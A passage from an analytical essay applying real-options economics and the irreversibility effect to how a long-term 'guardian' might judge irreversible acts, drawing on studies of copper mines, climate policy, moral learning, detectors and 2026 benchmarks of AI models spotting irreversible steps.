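*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) extends the result to a profit that can rise or fall in every period. A government cap on very high profits would make the project less valuable, but it would not change the profit level at which a firm should enter, as long as the cap was above that level.

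The principle holds only if delay does not reduce the good outcomes. In the widget factory, waiting a year loses only that year's sales. In the earlier project that costs 1 and pays 4 or nothing, waiting postpones the payoff, so it loses more when the payoff is larger. With β at 0.9, the planner should act at once if a success would pay more than 11.

An act's potential benefits therefore give a guardian reason to hurry only to the extent that delay would reduce them. Guardians reviewing an act should spend most of their effort on how it could prove to be a mistake and how soon anyone would find out.

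### When part of the cost can be recovered

So far we have assumed that the firm could recover nothing after building the widget factory. Suppose instead that it can sell the factory next year if the widget price falls to 100. Keeping the factory would then be worth 1,100, so an offer below that changes nothing. The further an offer is above 1,100, the less the firm loses by having built too early. At 1,480, or 92.5 percent of what the factory cost, building now is as good as waiting.

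The same pattern appears when the firm can act at any time. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, consider a project that costs $1 million and produces 10 million units a year, which sell at a price that drifts randomly. If the firm can recover none of the cost, it should start when the price reaches about 1.4 cents. If it can recover 98 percent, it should start at 1.2 cents, and if it can recover everything, at 1 cent. Nearly half of this reduction comes from recovering the last 2 percent of the cost, while being able to recover only half of the cost hardly lowers the starting price.

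The last few percent matter so much because a firm that can leave for free can enter and exit whenever the price crosses a threshold. Even a small loss on each exit makes this expensive, so the firm waits for a clearer signal. Most real investments involve more than a small loss. Davis and Cairns cite estimates that firms can recover 87 percent of the cost in American manufacturing as a whole, but only 28 percent in aerospace.

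Costly reversal also creates a range of prices in which the firm should leave things as they are. This is the main result of Abel and Eberly's *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), which studies a firm that must sell its equipment for less than it paid. In Davis and Cairns's example with 98 percent recovery, the firm should start the project when the price reaches 1.2 cents but not close it until the price drops to 0.8 cents. At 1 cent, it should leave the project as it is, whether idle or running. A guardian might likewise be right to block a new act but leave an identical earlier one in place, on the same evidence.

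Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that being able to pull out later strengthens the case for investing now, while being able to expand later weakens it. People who propose an act therefore have a reason to make it easier to undo. But if Davis and Cairns's numbers are typical, a guardian should not relax its threshold much for an act that is only half reversible.

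### Do firms and people wait?

Copper mines are a good place to test the theory because a mine is nearly worthless for any other purpose and the price of copper is public. In *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995) studied 38 Canadian mining firms that made 60 major investments (new mines or expansions of more than 20 percent), mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. For each investment they also included up to six earlier years in which the firm could have invested but did not, which gave 355 observations.

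In their version of the model, a firm should invest when the copper price reaches its average total cost multiplied by k/(k − 1). They estimated the growth and volatility of the copper price using only data from before each decision, which firms could have known at the time. They then calculated the markup implied by option theory and compared it with the prices at which firms actually invested. Those prices would vary in proportion to the markup if firms followed option theory, but would not depend on it if they followed the NPV rule.

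The recommended markups averaged between 43 and 100 percent, depending on how the calculation treated risk. In all three versions of the test, firms invested at higher prices when the theory recommended a higher markup, which is evidence against the NPV rule. In two versions, the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from an exactly proportional one. The third, which assumes that investors can match the project's risks with assets they can buy, failed this stricter test. It also relied on a simplification that the data rejected, so the failure is hard to interpret.

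The estimated effect of uncertainty was modest. In one version, a 10 percent increase in volatility raised the trigger price by about 2 percent. The sample includes only projects that eventually went ahead, so it can show that firms waited before investing but not how many good mines never opened. In the version published in 2001, Harchaoui and Lasserre reported that the model satisfactorily explained both the size and the timing of the investments. Simulations in which copper prices tended to return to a normal level suggested that this result did not depend on assuming that prices drift randomly.

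*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* provides broader support for the theory, finding that a panel of American manufacturing firms invested less when uncertainty was higher. This is weaker evidence than a test of the trigger price itself, because firms could invest less under uncertainty for many reasons besides option value. Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, a study of the opening of American copper mines, also point out that long construction times can reverse the prediction. A firm that waits for a high price before it starts digging may find that the price has fallen again by the time the mine is ready.

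According to the *irreversibility effect*, which goes back to Henry, people who expect to learn more should commit themselves less today, at least under certain conditions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this on students in a laboratory. The students first chose a portfolio, which determined how much freedom they would have later, and then made an investment decision. The researchers varied how much information the students could expect to receive between the two choices. As predicted, the students chose more flexible portfolios when they expected more information.

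Willinger and Rauchs (1996) add in a companion paper that people who do not maximize expected utility, as the standard economic model of rational choice assumes they do, could also behave this way. This makes the result more useful as a description of people, but weaker evidence that the students were doing anything like the theory's calculation.

Farmers seem to recognize that waiting has value more easily than they judge how much value it has. Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff, in *Does timing matter?*, asked farmers to decide repeatedly when to invest in an agricultural technology and when to give it up. Neither the NPV rule nor option theory predicted their choices exactly, but option theory came closer, and the farmers learned to take more account of the value of waiting as they repeated the task. A guardian could seldom learn this way, because it could not practice decisions such as whether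 to settle a galaxy.

### Why a guardian cannot simply use the formula

The model assumes that the decision-maker knows V today and is uncertain only about how it will change, so it needs something like the copper price that a mining company can look up. McDonald and Siegel state this assumption explicitly for the Everglades canal. The government cannot sell the canal's future benefits to find out what they are worth, so V is the analysts' best guess, and the model treats the guess as correct. Davis and Cairns note that even for ordinary projects, the value and the lost yield may both be unobservable.

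A guardian would have only a rough estimate of V, based partly on values that people were still working out. If it approved an act the first time its estimate reached twice the cost, it would often be responding to an error, because a noisy estimate will sometimes cross the threshold by chance. Requiring the estimate to stay above the threshold for a while, or asking several groups to estimate V independently, would be safer. The guardian would also have no market from which to infer the discount rate. Pindyck warns that if no traded asset moves with V, no theory identifies the correct rate without restrictive assumptions about people's attitudes to risk.

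The volatility is just as hard to estimate. Harchaoui and Lasserre could estimate it for copper from decades of prices, but nobody has a comparable record for the value of redesigning human biology. Two equally careful guardians could easily guess 10 percent and 60 percent. With the discount rate and lost yield both at 4 percent, the first would set the threshold at 1.4 times cost and the second at 6.3 times.

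The model also assumes that V will always remain equally unpredictable. This suits copper, whose price will never settle, but a long reflection is supposed to bring people closer to an answer. Over long periods, the assumption has extreme effects. If the discount rate and lost yield are both 0.1 percent, which might suit someone who cares about the far future nearly as much as the present, a volatility of 20 percent puts the threshold at 22 times cost. A guardian using that figure would block almost everything, on the strange assumption that its opinions would still swing by a fifth every year after a thousand years of thought.

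Another of Bernanke's examples fits reflection better. An investor's beliefs are like an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white ones is the estimated chance of a good outcome and each new observation adds a marble. With two of each color, one more white marble raises the estimate from 50 to 60 percent. With fifty of each, the estimate rises only to 50.5 percent. Bernanke proves that, for the same estimate, an investor with more marbles should be more willing to commit, because further news is less likely to change the decision. So a guardian could lower its threshold as its judgments stopped changing. But people can also stop changing their minds because they have stopped looking for evidence, and that would not justify a lower threshold.

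In the model, the right to invest belongs to the firm, but others may be able to destroy a guardian's option. McDonald and Siegel allow for a constant yearly risk that the project suddenly becomes worthless, for example because another inventor brings out something better. They show that this has the same effect as adding that risk, in percentage points, to the discount rate while leaving the expected growth of V, apart from that risk, unchanged. Where the threshold was 2, a yearly risk of 4 percent lowers it to 1.64, and a risk of 10 percent lowers it to 1.46.

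A guardian's position is worse than this, because its own decisions may affect the risk of losing the option. If it blocks careful people and cannot stop careless ones, the irreversible act may happen anyway, and the delay will have preserved nothing. Still, even a very high risk only lowers the threshold towards 1. It can justify giving up the extra margin for waiting but not, by itself, an act whose expected costs exceed its expected benefits.

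## Checking whether expected learning justifies more caution

The 1974 result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry holds for all-or-nothing choices such as the dam, the ring road and the copper mine. The more a planner expects to learn, the weaker the case for an irreversible act today. But many choices are matters of degree, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit or how many hectares to pave. For these, expecting to learn more can justify more caution, less caution or no change.

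Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that the all-or-nothing result holds for any improvement in the expected news and any attitude to risk, as long as nobody can undo the act. If undoing it is possible but expensive, the result can fail. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, show that the effect of learning then depends on the value of later news to a planner who waits, minus its value to a planner who acts. The second value is zero for a fully irreversible act, but otherwise it can be the larger of the two.

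Suppose a dam is worth 50 and the valley will prove to be worth either 180 or 60, with even odds. A planner who has kept the valley would go on keeping it in either case, so news about its value is worth nothing. Now suppose the planner has already built the dam, and removing it and restoring the valley would cost 40. Without news, the planner would remove the dam, for an average value of 120 − 40 = 80. With news, the planner would remove it only if the valley is worth 180, for an average value of (140 + 50)/2 = 95. News is therefore worth 15 after building and nothing after waiting, so the prospect of learning raises the value of building relative to waiting. A guardian can rely on the 1974 result only if undoing the act would cost more than anyone would pay.

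### What "better information" means

Economists usually compare sources of news using statistician David Blackwell's definition. One source is better than another if everybody would be at least as well off using it, whatever decision they face. Equivalently, the worse source is a garbled copy of the better one. For example, if a clerk sometimes swaps the results of a valley survey at random before passing them on, the clerk's version cannot be more useful than the original, because anyone with the original could scramble it themselves.

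Not all sources can be ranked this way. A survey of the valley's plants may be better for one decision and a survey of its fish for another.

The theory mostly uses a third version of the definition, in which better information spreads later beliefs more widely around today's belief. If a planner now thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the valley is precious, a weak survey might move that to 40 or 60 percent, a strong one to 10 or 90 percent, and a perfect one to 0 or 100 percent. The possible later beliefs must average 50 percent in each case, because a planner who expected to become more confident on average should already be more confident.

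### Epstein's condition

Let x be today's choice, such as the number of hectares of farmland to keep. Let J(x, b) be the best value the planner can expect later, given x and the beliefs b that the planner will hold by then. The slope of J with respect to x is the later value of one more unit of x. Epstein's theorem concerns how this slope varies with b:

- If the slope is convex in b, better information justifies a larger x today.
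- If the slope is concave in b, better information justifies a smaller x today.

This again follows from Jensen's inequality, because spreading out the later beliefs raises the average of a convex function and lowers that of a concave one. If the slope is linear in b, information does not change x. If it is convex in some places and concave in others, some improvements in information raise x and others lower it.

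Epstein gives an example where the irreversibility effect holds. A planner can pave more farmland later but cannot turn a road back into a farm. Suppose the last hectare will be worth either 30 more or 30 less as farmland than as road (the figures are invented). If b is the probability the planner later assigns to farmland being better, the hectare is worth 60b − 30 more as farmland on average. The planner will pave it if this is negative, so having kept it as farmland until then is worth the larger of 60b − 30 and zero. That function is flat up to b = ½ and then rises, so it is convex.

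If the planner's belief will still be 50 percent later, keeping the hectare is worth nothing extra. If the belief will move to 20 or 80 percent, keeping it is worth an extra 9 on average, and if the planner will learn the truth, an extra 15. The planner should therefore keep more farmland when expecting more informative reports. But being unable to tell reports apart does no harm if they would lead to the same decision. For example, a planner who couldn't tell a report of 70 percent from one of 90 percent would keep the hectare either way.

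The effect can fail when people decide how much to save. Spending is irreversible too, since money spent this year is not available next year. Suppose someone has 1,000 to spend over three years and cares equally about each year. Money saved in the first year earns nothing. Money saved in the second year is equally likely to keep its value or quadruple. The saver may or may not find out which will happen before deciding how much to save in the second year.

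Whether expected learning justifies more caution depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. If it is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a little extra consumption, and if it is 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter.

| Relative risk aversion | Best first-year saving without news | Best first-year saving with news |
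|---|---|---|
| ½ | 765 | 769 |
| 1 | 667 | 667 |
| 2 | 642 | 639 |

The differences are small, but they go in opposite directions. News lets the saver invest the right amount in the second year, which makes money more useful then and is a reason to save more now. It also makes the saver better off in later years on average, which is a reason to save less. In Epstein's model, the second reason outweighs the first whenever relative risk aversion is above 1.

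### Is risk aversion to blame?

In that model, a single number controls both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) uses a more general model that separates the two, and simulates savings for a wide range of values. Learning reduced savings only in cases where people were reluctant to substitute consumption in one year for consumption in another, and this could happen whether their risk aversion was low or high.

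Narain and colleagues consider this failure a special case, because project appraisals normally just add up discounted benefits over time. That reasoning is fair for a dam but less reassuring for a long reflection, where people might refuse to accept much worse lives for the sake of descendants who will be wiser and perhaps richer.

Narain and colleagues also reexamine an example that Freixas and Laffont constructed in 1984, in which the irreversibility effect fails. In that example, a planner who keeps enough of a resource can choose a compromise that works well whatever the news turns out to be, so news is worth less to the planner with more options. Freixas and Laffont ruled out such cases by requiring, roughly, that the overall value of today's choice has a single peak. Narain and colleagues changed the example so that it still broke this requirement but the effect held, which shows that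 the requirement is stricter than necessary. A later version of their work, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, gives a more direct condition: the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

### Why learning can justify higher emissions

The irreversibility effect may not apply to climate policy, even though greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions. In an empirical model, they found that for most parameter values people should cut emissions less today if they expect to learn more about the damage.

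This can happen in a small invented example with two periods. Emitting e units in a period brings a benefit of e − e²/2, so people would emit 1 unit in each period if warming were harmless. The damage is h/2 times the square of total emissions, where h is equally likely to be 0 or 3.

| Situation | Best emissions today |
|---|---|
| No news before the second period | 0.25 |
| News, and people can take gas back out of the air | 0.45 |
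| News, but nobody can take gas back out | 0.40 |

Irreversibility calls for caution here, since it lowers the best level of emissions from 0.45 to 0.40. But people who expect to learn how severe warming will be should still emit more today than people who do not. If warming proves severe, they will stop emitting in the second period. Each unit emitted today will then do less harm, because it will add to a smaller total than if they had kept emitting in ignorance.

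This result depends on the shapes of the benefit and damage curves. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, confirm it for quadratic curves like these, but find that learning makes no difference with certain logarithmic curves and favors lower emissions with certain square-root curves. It would be hard to tell from climate data which shape is right.

Money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to recover, and Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, treats this as a possible reason to delay spending it. Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, find that the buildup of the pollutant affects the best level of emissions more than this sunk investment does, but their model doesn't include learning.

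This makes it harder to say which choice is the flexible one. Salanié and Treich find that, when no hard limit restricts later choices, learning favors decisions that make later mistakes more harmful. Someone who will be well informed expects to make fewer mistakes, so they can accept more harm from each one. In the emissions example, emitting more today makes a wrong choice tomorrow more harmful, but a planner who will know the truth tomorrow can accept that.

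Narain and colleagues defend the link between learning and flexibility by redefining flexibility as the range of outcomes a choice leaves possible. They consider a firm that must order its machines now but can hire workers later, once it knows more about prices. If workers can easily replace machines, a small order lets the firm produce the widest range of output. Otherwise, a large order does. Under this definition, the firm in their model should always choose more flexibility when it expects to learn more. This suggests that a guardian should look at the range of outcomes people can still reach, since doing less of something may not keep that range wide.

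### Prudence and the precautionary principle

Under a well-known version of the *precautionary principle*, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention where serious or irreversible damage threatens. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) test the stronger idea that people should do more to prevent harm now *because* they expect science to improve.

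In their model, people consume something that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on how much they have consumed in total. Before the second period, they learn more about how toxic it is. The answer depends on two properties of v, the function that converts consumption into welfare:

- absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value
- absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly people want to save when their future becomes riskier

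Better information justifies consuming less today only if P is at least 2A. Information makes people better off later on average, which encourages them to consume more now, and how much more depends on A. But it also makes their future consumption less predictable, because they will respond to what they learn. Prudent people save more as a result, and how much more depends on P.

If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then at consumption c, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c. The condition becomes γ ≤ 1, the same threshold as in the savings example. This is hard to check because Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. Even when P exceeds 2A, they can guarantee the result only for certain welfare functions, for small risks, or when the damage has two possible levels.

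In their simulations, the most informative news would move the odds between two levels of damage from 50–50 to 70–30 one way or the other. With γ at ½, the prospect of this news reduced the best initial consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people could not reduce the accumulated stock faster than it decayed. With γ at 1, news mattered only because of this irreversibility. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, so a little more news sometimes justified consuming less and sometimes more.

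Narain and colleagues object that conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect. The case with γ at 2 supports them, because the condition fails there but some improvements in news still justify caution. However, a planner who wants a guarantee that the effect holds for every possible improvement in news does need such a condition.

Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects interfere. This doesn't contradict the wording of the Rio Declaration, since prevention can be worth its cost on present evidence even if the prospect of learning adds nothing to the case for it. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence and that governments can use the principle as a cover for protectionism.

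The guarantee is even weaker if a choice can be reversed at a cost that rises smoothly. The standard proofs for choices of degree treat irreversibility as a hard limit, with no cost on one side and an infinite cost on the other. When Salanié and Treich replaced this limit with smoothly rising costs in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest example, the effect of learning depended on how sharply the costs of adjustment accelerate.

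A guardian deciding how much of something to allow should therefore calculate the best amount twice, once with the expected news and once without it. If the amounts are the same, learning gives no reason for a stricter limit. If the amount with news is larger, tightening the limit "because we will know more later" would be a mistake.

### When the unknown is what people will value

News about a valley may concern its plants or how much people will care about them. Fisher and Hanemann include both kinds of news among the things people may learn too late to save a polluted lake.

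Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, studied how far this justifies conserving more. Their first model has a fixed stock of something like oil, which people can only use up. At some unknown date, tastes change once and for all. The benefit of using oil is then multiplied either by 1 + α, with probability q, or by 1 − β, with probability 1 − q. The average multiplier is

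q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

If the average multiplier equals 1, people should use the oil at the same rate as if tastes were never going to change. An even chance of a 30 percent rise or a 30 percent fall is therefore no reason to conserve. But an even chance of a 50 percent rise or a 30 percent fall makes the average multiplier 1.1, which is a reason to conserve.

This is consistent with the idea that uncertainty makes waiting valuable, because news is worth waiting for only if it can change a later decision. The multiplier scales all the remaining benefits equally, so people will spread the remaining oil over time in the same way whether tastes have gone up or down. The news is therefore worth nothing, and only the multiplier's average matters for how much oil to use now.

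Forests are different, because people value them standing as well as cut. If people come to care more or less about standing forest, they will want to stop cutting at a different point, so the news can change what they do. Beltratti and colleagues found that when tastes might change, the amount of forest worth keeping beforehand could be larger or smaller than if tastes were certain to stay the same. It was smaller when there was only a small chance that people would come to care more. An earlier report, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), put more weight on the case for conservation. It found that uncertainty about future preferences could be a powerful reason to conserve, and in some conditions had the same effect as a lower discount rate.

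### Moral learning or drift?

In these models, the planner tries to satisfy whatever preferences people will have, whereas the long reflection is meant to improve those preferences. The models can be extended to cover such improvement if the planner treats the true value of an act as unknown and reflection as a survey that may be more or less reliable.

The original dam is again worth 100, and the valley is worth either 180 or nothing, with even odds. This time everyone knows what lives in the valley, but nobody is sure whether wild places matter for their own sake. Suppose reflection eventually leads to a verdict that is right with probability r, whether or not they do, and that people act on it. Half the time the verdict favors the valley, which is then worth 180r on average. The other half of the time people build the dam. Waiting is therefore worth 90r + 50, compared with 100 for building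 now.

| Chance that the verdict is right | Value of waiting | Gain over building now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 | 40 |
| 75% | 117.5 | 17.5 |
| 56% | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 95 | −5 |

The loss in the last row could not occur with an ordinary survey. A planner who knows that a survey is no better than a coin toss can ignore it and build the dam anyway. People whose values have changed are unlikely to ignore the change, because they will judge the dam by their new values.

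Reflection therefore adds option value only if it could change the decision and the change would be an improvement on average. If people would approve an act under every moral view they might plausibly reach, reflection could not change the decision, and a guardian gains nothing by delaying the act. If values merely drift, for example because of fashion, propaganda or the interests of whoever runs the schools, the decision can change as much as it would through insight, but the change is not an improvement on average.

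Whether random drift in tastes matters depends on the guardian's purpose. If its purpose is to give future people what they want, as in Beltratti and colleagues' models, it has a reason to wait and see how tastes change. In the example, waiting would be worth the full 40 if the valley's value were just how much future people cared about it. But if the guardian's purpose is to discover what is worth wanting, random drift belongs in the last row of the table.

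Predictability can help distinguish learning from a mere change of taste. By the definition of better information, the average of someone's possible later beliefs should equal their belief today, so a person who is really learning cannot predict which way their beliefs will move on average. If people confidently expect their descendants to have good reasons to care more about wild places, they should care more already. If they expect only a change of taste, waiting for it will teach them nothing about what wild places are worth. The test cannot confirm that a change is learning, because random drift is unpredictable too.

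A guardian could also check whether people changed their minds because of arguments their predecessors would have recognized as good, and whether groups that started with different views and had little contact reached the same conclusion. Neither check is conclusive, since separate groups can share a bias, but the guardian only needs reflection to be reliable enough for the decision at hand. If delay cost nothing and the dam were worth 90, the same as the valley on average, any verdict more reliable than a coin toss would justify waiting. If the dam were worth 150, the verdict would have to be right more than five times in six.

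## Deciding when an act is only possibly irreversible

Anyone who floods a valley knows the old valley is gone. But people who rewrite a constitution or release engineered mosquitoes into the wild may not know whether a later generation could reverse what they did. They have to judge how likely the act is to be a mistake and, if it is one, how likely it is to be irreversible.

### Stuck in which direction?

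Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, studied how large a policy should be at the start when nobody knows whether it will be possible to change it later. A policy that may be impossible to scale back should start smaller than a freely adjustable one, and a policy that may be impossible to expand should start larger. If both may be impossible, the best starting scale can be either smaller or larger than that of a freely adjustable policy.

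Suppose a town needs 6 kilometers of sea wall for the next ten years. After that it will need either 2 or 10 kilometers, with even odds. In each period, the cost of having the wrong length is the square of the error in kilometers, so a wall 2 kilometers too long or too short costs 4.

| Chance of being stuck | Best length now if the town may be unable to shorten the wall | Best length now if it may be unable to lengthen the wall |
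|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 km | 6 km |
| 10% | 5.8 km | 6.2 km |
| 50% | 5.2 km | 6.8 km |
| 100% | 4.7 km | 7.3 km |

Even a small chance of being stuck changes the best length a little. Viscusi shows that this happens whenever there is any chance that the town will want to change the length in the direction it cannot. If the town were going to need either 7 or 10 kilometers, it would never want to shorten a 6-kilometer wall, so it should build 6 as before.

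The town can ignore every future in which it will be able to correct the wall, which makes the calculation simpler than it looks. Viscusi's condition compares the cost of a slightly larger policy today with the benefits it brings only in cases where today's scale will stay in force.

In a follow-up, *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, Viscusi (1988) found that irreversibility mainly favors starting smaller than a short-sighted planner would, but that the cost of changing the project later can overturn this. If every later extension of a wall means paying to bring the builders back, building more at once may be better.

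A guardian's powers only help against acts that people could not take back. If the danger is that an opportunity will close, the guardian can only let people act.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, studied a case more relevant to a guardian, where development may turn out to be permanent. The best amount of development then lies between what would be best if it were certainly reversible and what would be best if it were certainly permanent. It falls as the chance of permanence rises, and Mäler notes that this holds even if no one expects to learn more. So doubt about reversibility is a reason for some caution, but treating every doubtful act as permanent would be too cautious.

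### A cut-off for yes-or-no decisions

The sea wall decision is about how much to build. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to launch a probe, it is easier to use a cut-off, which is the highest chance of irreversibility at which going ahead is still right. The cut-off derived here is an illustration that uses invented figures, not a published result.

People can act now or one period later, when they will know whether the act is good or bad. Let

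- b be the average gain from acting one period early
- q be the chance that the act proves good
- p be the chance that nobody can undo it
- L be the loss if it proves bad and nobody can undo it
- c be the cost if it proves bad and people undo it, including the harm done in the meantime

Acting early is right if

b > (1 − q) × [pL + (1 − p)c]

This is Bernanke's rule, which compares the cost of delay with the expected cost of a mistake, except that the size of the mistake is now an average over two cases. Solving for p gives the cut-off:

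p* = (b/(1 − q) − c) / (L − c)

When b is 1, q is 0.9, L is 100 and c is 2, the expected cost of a mistake is 0.2 + 9.8p. People should act early if p is below about 8 percent and wait if p is higher. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Cut-off for p |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| L is 1,000 | 0.8% |
| L is 10,000 | 0.08% |
| b is 0.5 | 3.1% |
| q is 0.95 | 18% |
| c is 10 | 0% |
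| b is 10 | 100% |

In the last two rows, it makes no difference whether the act is reversible. If undoing a mistake costs 10, acting early gains nothing on average, even when people can certainly undo the mistake. If acting early gains 10, it is worth the risk even when they certainly cannot undo a mistake. Checking for such cases first could avoid a long argument about reversibility.

The cut-off depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the news will arrive on time. If it has only an even chance of doing so, and people would go ahead without it, waiting prevents half as many mistakes and the cut-off rises to 18 percent. The second is that irreversible acts are no more likely to be bad than reversible ones. If irreversible acts were bad 20 percent of the time instead of 10, the cut-off would fall to 4 percent. A higher rate is plausible because people who want to entrench their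 own power have a reason to choose acts that are hard to undo.

Programmers already use a rough version of the rule. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions under which an AI coding assistant may edit files and run tests freely, but must ask the user before it deletes branches, sends messages or does anything else that is hard to reverse. The stated reason is that pausing does little harm and an unwanted act can do a great deal, so b is small and L is large. A guardian would often face a large L too, but it could not assume a small b, because its pauses might last for generations.

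The rule applies to each act separately, so it leaves out harms that build up over many acts and the total risk from many small permissions.

### Sorting acts with an imperfect detector

A guardian reviewing thousands of proposals could not study each one closely. It would need some quick way to pick out the suspicious ones, whether a checklist, a panel of experts or an AI system. Suppose that 1 percent of acts are irreversible, that the detector flags 90 percent of those, and that it wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. For 10,000 acts, this gives:

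| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible acts | 90 | 10 |
| Reversible acts | 495 | 9,405 |
| Chance that an act is irreversible | 15% | 0.1% |

Most flagged acts are reversible, because reversible acts are much more common. But the chance that an act is irreversible is 15 percent if it is flagged, which is above the cut-off of 8 percent, and 0.1 percent if it is not. So with L at 100, the guardian should hold the flagged acts and let the others pass.

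This policy is right, even though most of its holds prove to be mistakes. Holding 585 acts for one period costs 585, but it prevents about 9 permanent losses of 100 each and about 50 reversible mistakes that cost 2 each, which comes to 999. Of the 585 acts, 90 are irreversible, and only about 9 of those would also have proved bad, so the other 576 are false blocks. A guardian can therefore do its job well even if more than 98 percent of its holds are false blocks, though that record would be hard to defend in public.

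If L is 10,000, the cut-off falls to 0.08 percent. Even the unflagged acts are then too risky, since 10 out of 9,415 is about 0.11 percent, so the guardian should hold every act, whether or not the detector flags it. With these figures, the detector only affects decisions if L is between 54 and about 7,500. The guardian should let everything pass below that range and hold everything above it.

A better detector could fix this, but only if it missed fewer irreversible acts. Removing every false alarm would not be enough, because the 10 missed acts would still be about 0.1 percent of the 9,910 acts not flagged. If the detector missed 7 instead of 10, the guardian could release about 94 percent of all acts. When the possible losses are very large, working to find the missed cases can therefore do more for ordinary people's freedom to act than working to reduce false alarms.

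### What a test of reversibility is worth

Waiting reveals whether an act is bad. Closer investigation might reveal whether people could undo it, for example by releasing a second group of mosquitoes to eliminate the first.

If a flagged act has p = 15 percent and L = 100, acting early brings a gain of 1 and an average loss of 1.67, so without a test people should wait. A perfect test has an 85 percent chance of showing that the act is reversible, in which case people can act early for an average net gain of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it shows that the act is irreversible, they wait, as they would have anyway. People should therefore pay up to 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for the test.

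| Chance that the act is irreversible | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Act | 0.01 |
| 1% | Act | 0.09 |
| 8.2% | Either | 0.73 |
| 15% | Wait | 0.68 |
| 50% | Wait | 0.40 |

A real test will make mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the detector, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's, its value for this act falls from 0.68 to about 0.51.

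Like the quasi-option value, the test is worth most at the cut-off, where the decision is closest. A more general version of this point follows from Viscusi's 1985 model, in which the value of the best policy is a convex function of the chance of irreversibility. By Jensen's inequality, better knowledge of that chance never has negative value. In the sea wall example, with a 50 percent chance that the town cannot shorten the wall, finding out in advance whether it can would reduce the expected cost of errors from 3.2 to about 2.7.

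With L at 10,000, a perfect test becomes more valuable for an unflagged act (0.80) than for a flagged one (0.68). Without a test, the guardian has to hold unflagged acts too, and a perfect test would almost always release them. For the guardian to release a flagged act safely, even a test that never raises a false alarm must miss fewer than one in 227 irreversible acts.

The test must also be quick. In the example with L at 100, a test that takes half the period is worth only about a quarter of a unit, and one that takes 80 percent of it is worth nothing, because little is left to gain from acting early. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents that plan with a learned simulation of their surroundings. Being able to switch plans later helps only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something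 that changes its best plan.

Sometimes looking is irreversible. A laboratory test may use up the only sample, and reading a message may tell the sender that you have seen it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 short puzzle stories to test whether AI models notice this problem. In these stories, the model can read records and then travel back in time, usually to change one thing, but whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe may have left its dragon head behind in a hall. If the model looks at a photo of the head still on its stand, it can no longer go back and put the head on the van.

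In half of the stories, the best plan was to leave one such record unread. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56 percent of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39 percent, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28 percent and DeepSeek Flash in only 4 percent. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules cut the first three models' mistakes by between a third and a half. Attaching the reminder to every record reduced their rates to 1, 6 and 3 percent. These models could evidently work out the consequences, but they did so reliably only when prompted at each step. The time-travel rule is artificial, but the result suggests that a guardian should ask about reversibility every time it considers an act or a test, because a general principle in its charter might not be enough.

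### How well can machines spot irreversible acts?

The detector's error rates above are invented. Several 2026 studies measured how well AI systems do at similar tasks, and the results vary greatly.

Simulated robots offer the cleanest evidence because a computer can save the state of the simulated world, search for a way back from it, and then restore it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) used this method to label 44.9 million steps taken by simulated robots. It scored detectors by the chance that they give an irreversible case a higher risk rating than a reversible one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

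In a task where an arm pushes a cube that may slide off a table, a trained detector scored between 0.98 and 0.996 in all but the easiest version. A general-purpose model that interprets images and text scored only 0.52 when the researchers asked it directly. Yet a simple classifier using that model's internal features scored above 0.95, so the features contained relevant information that the model's answers did not reflect. The image-based detectors failed when the researchers moved them to a very different family of tasks.

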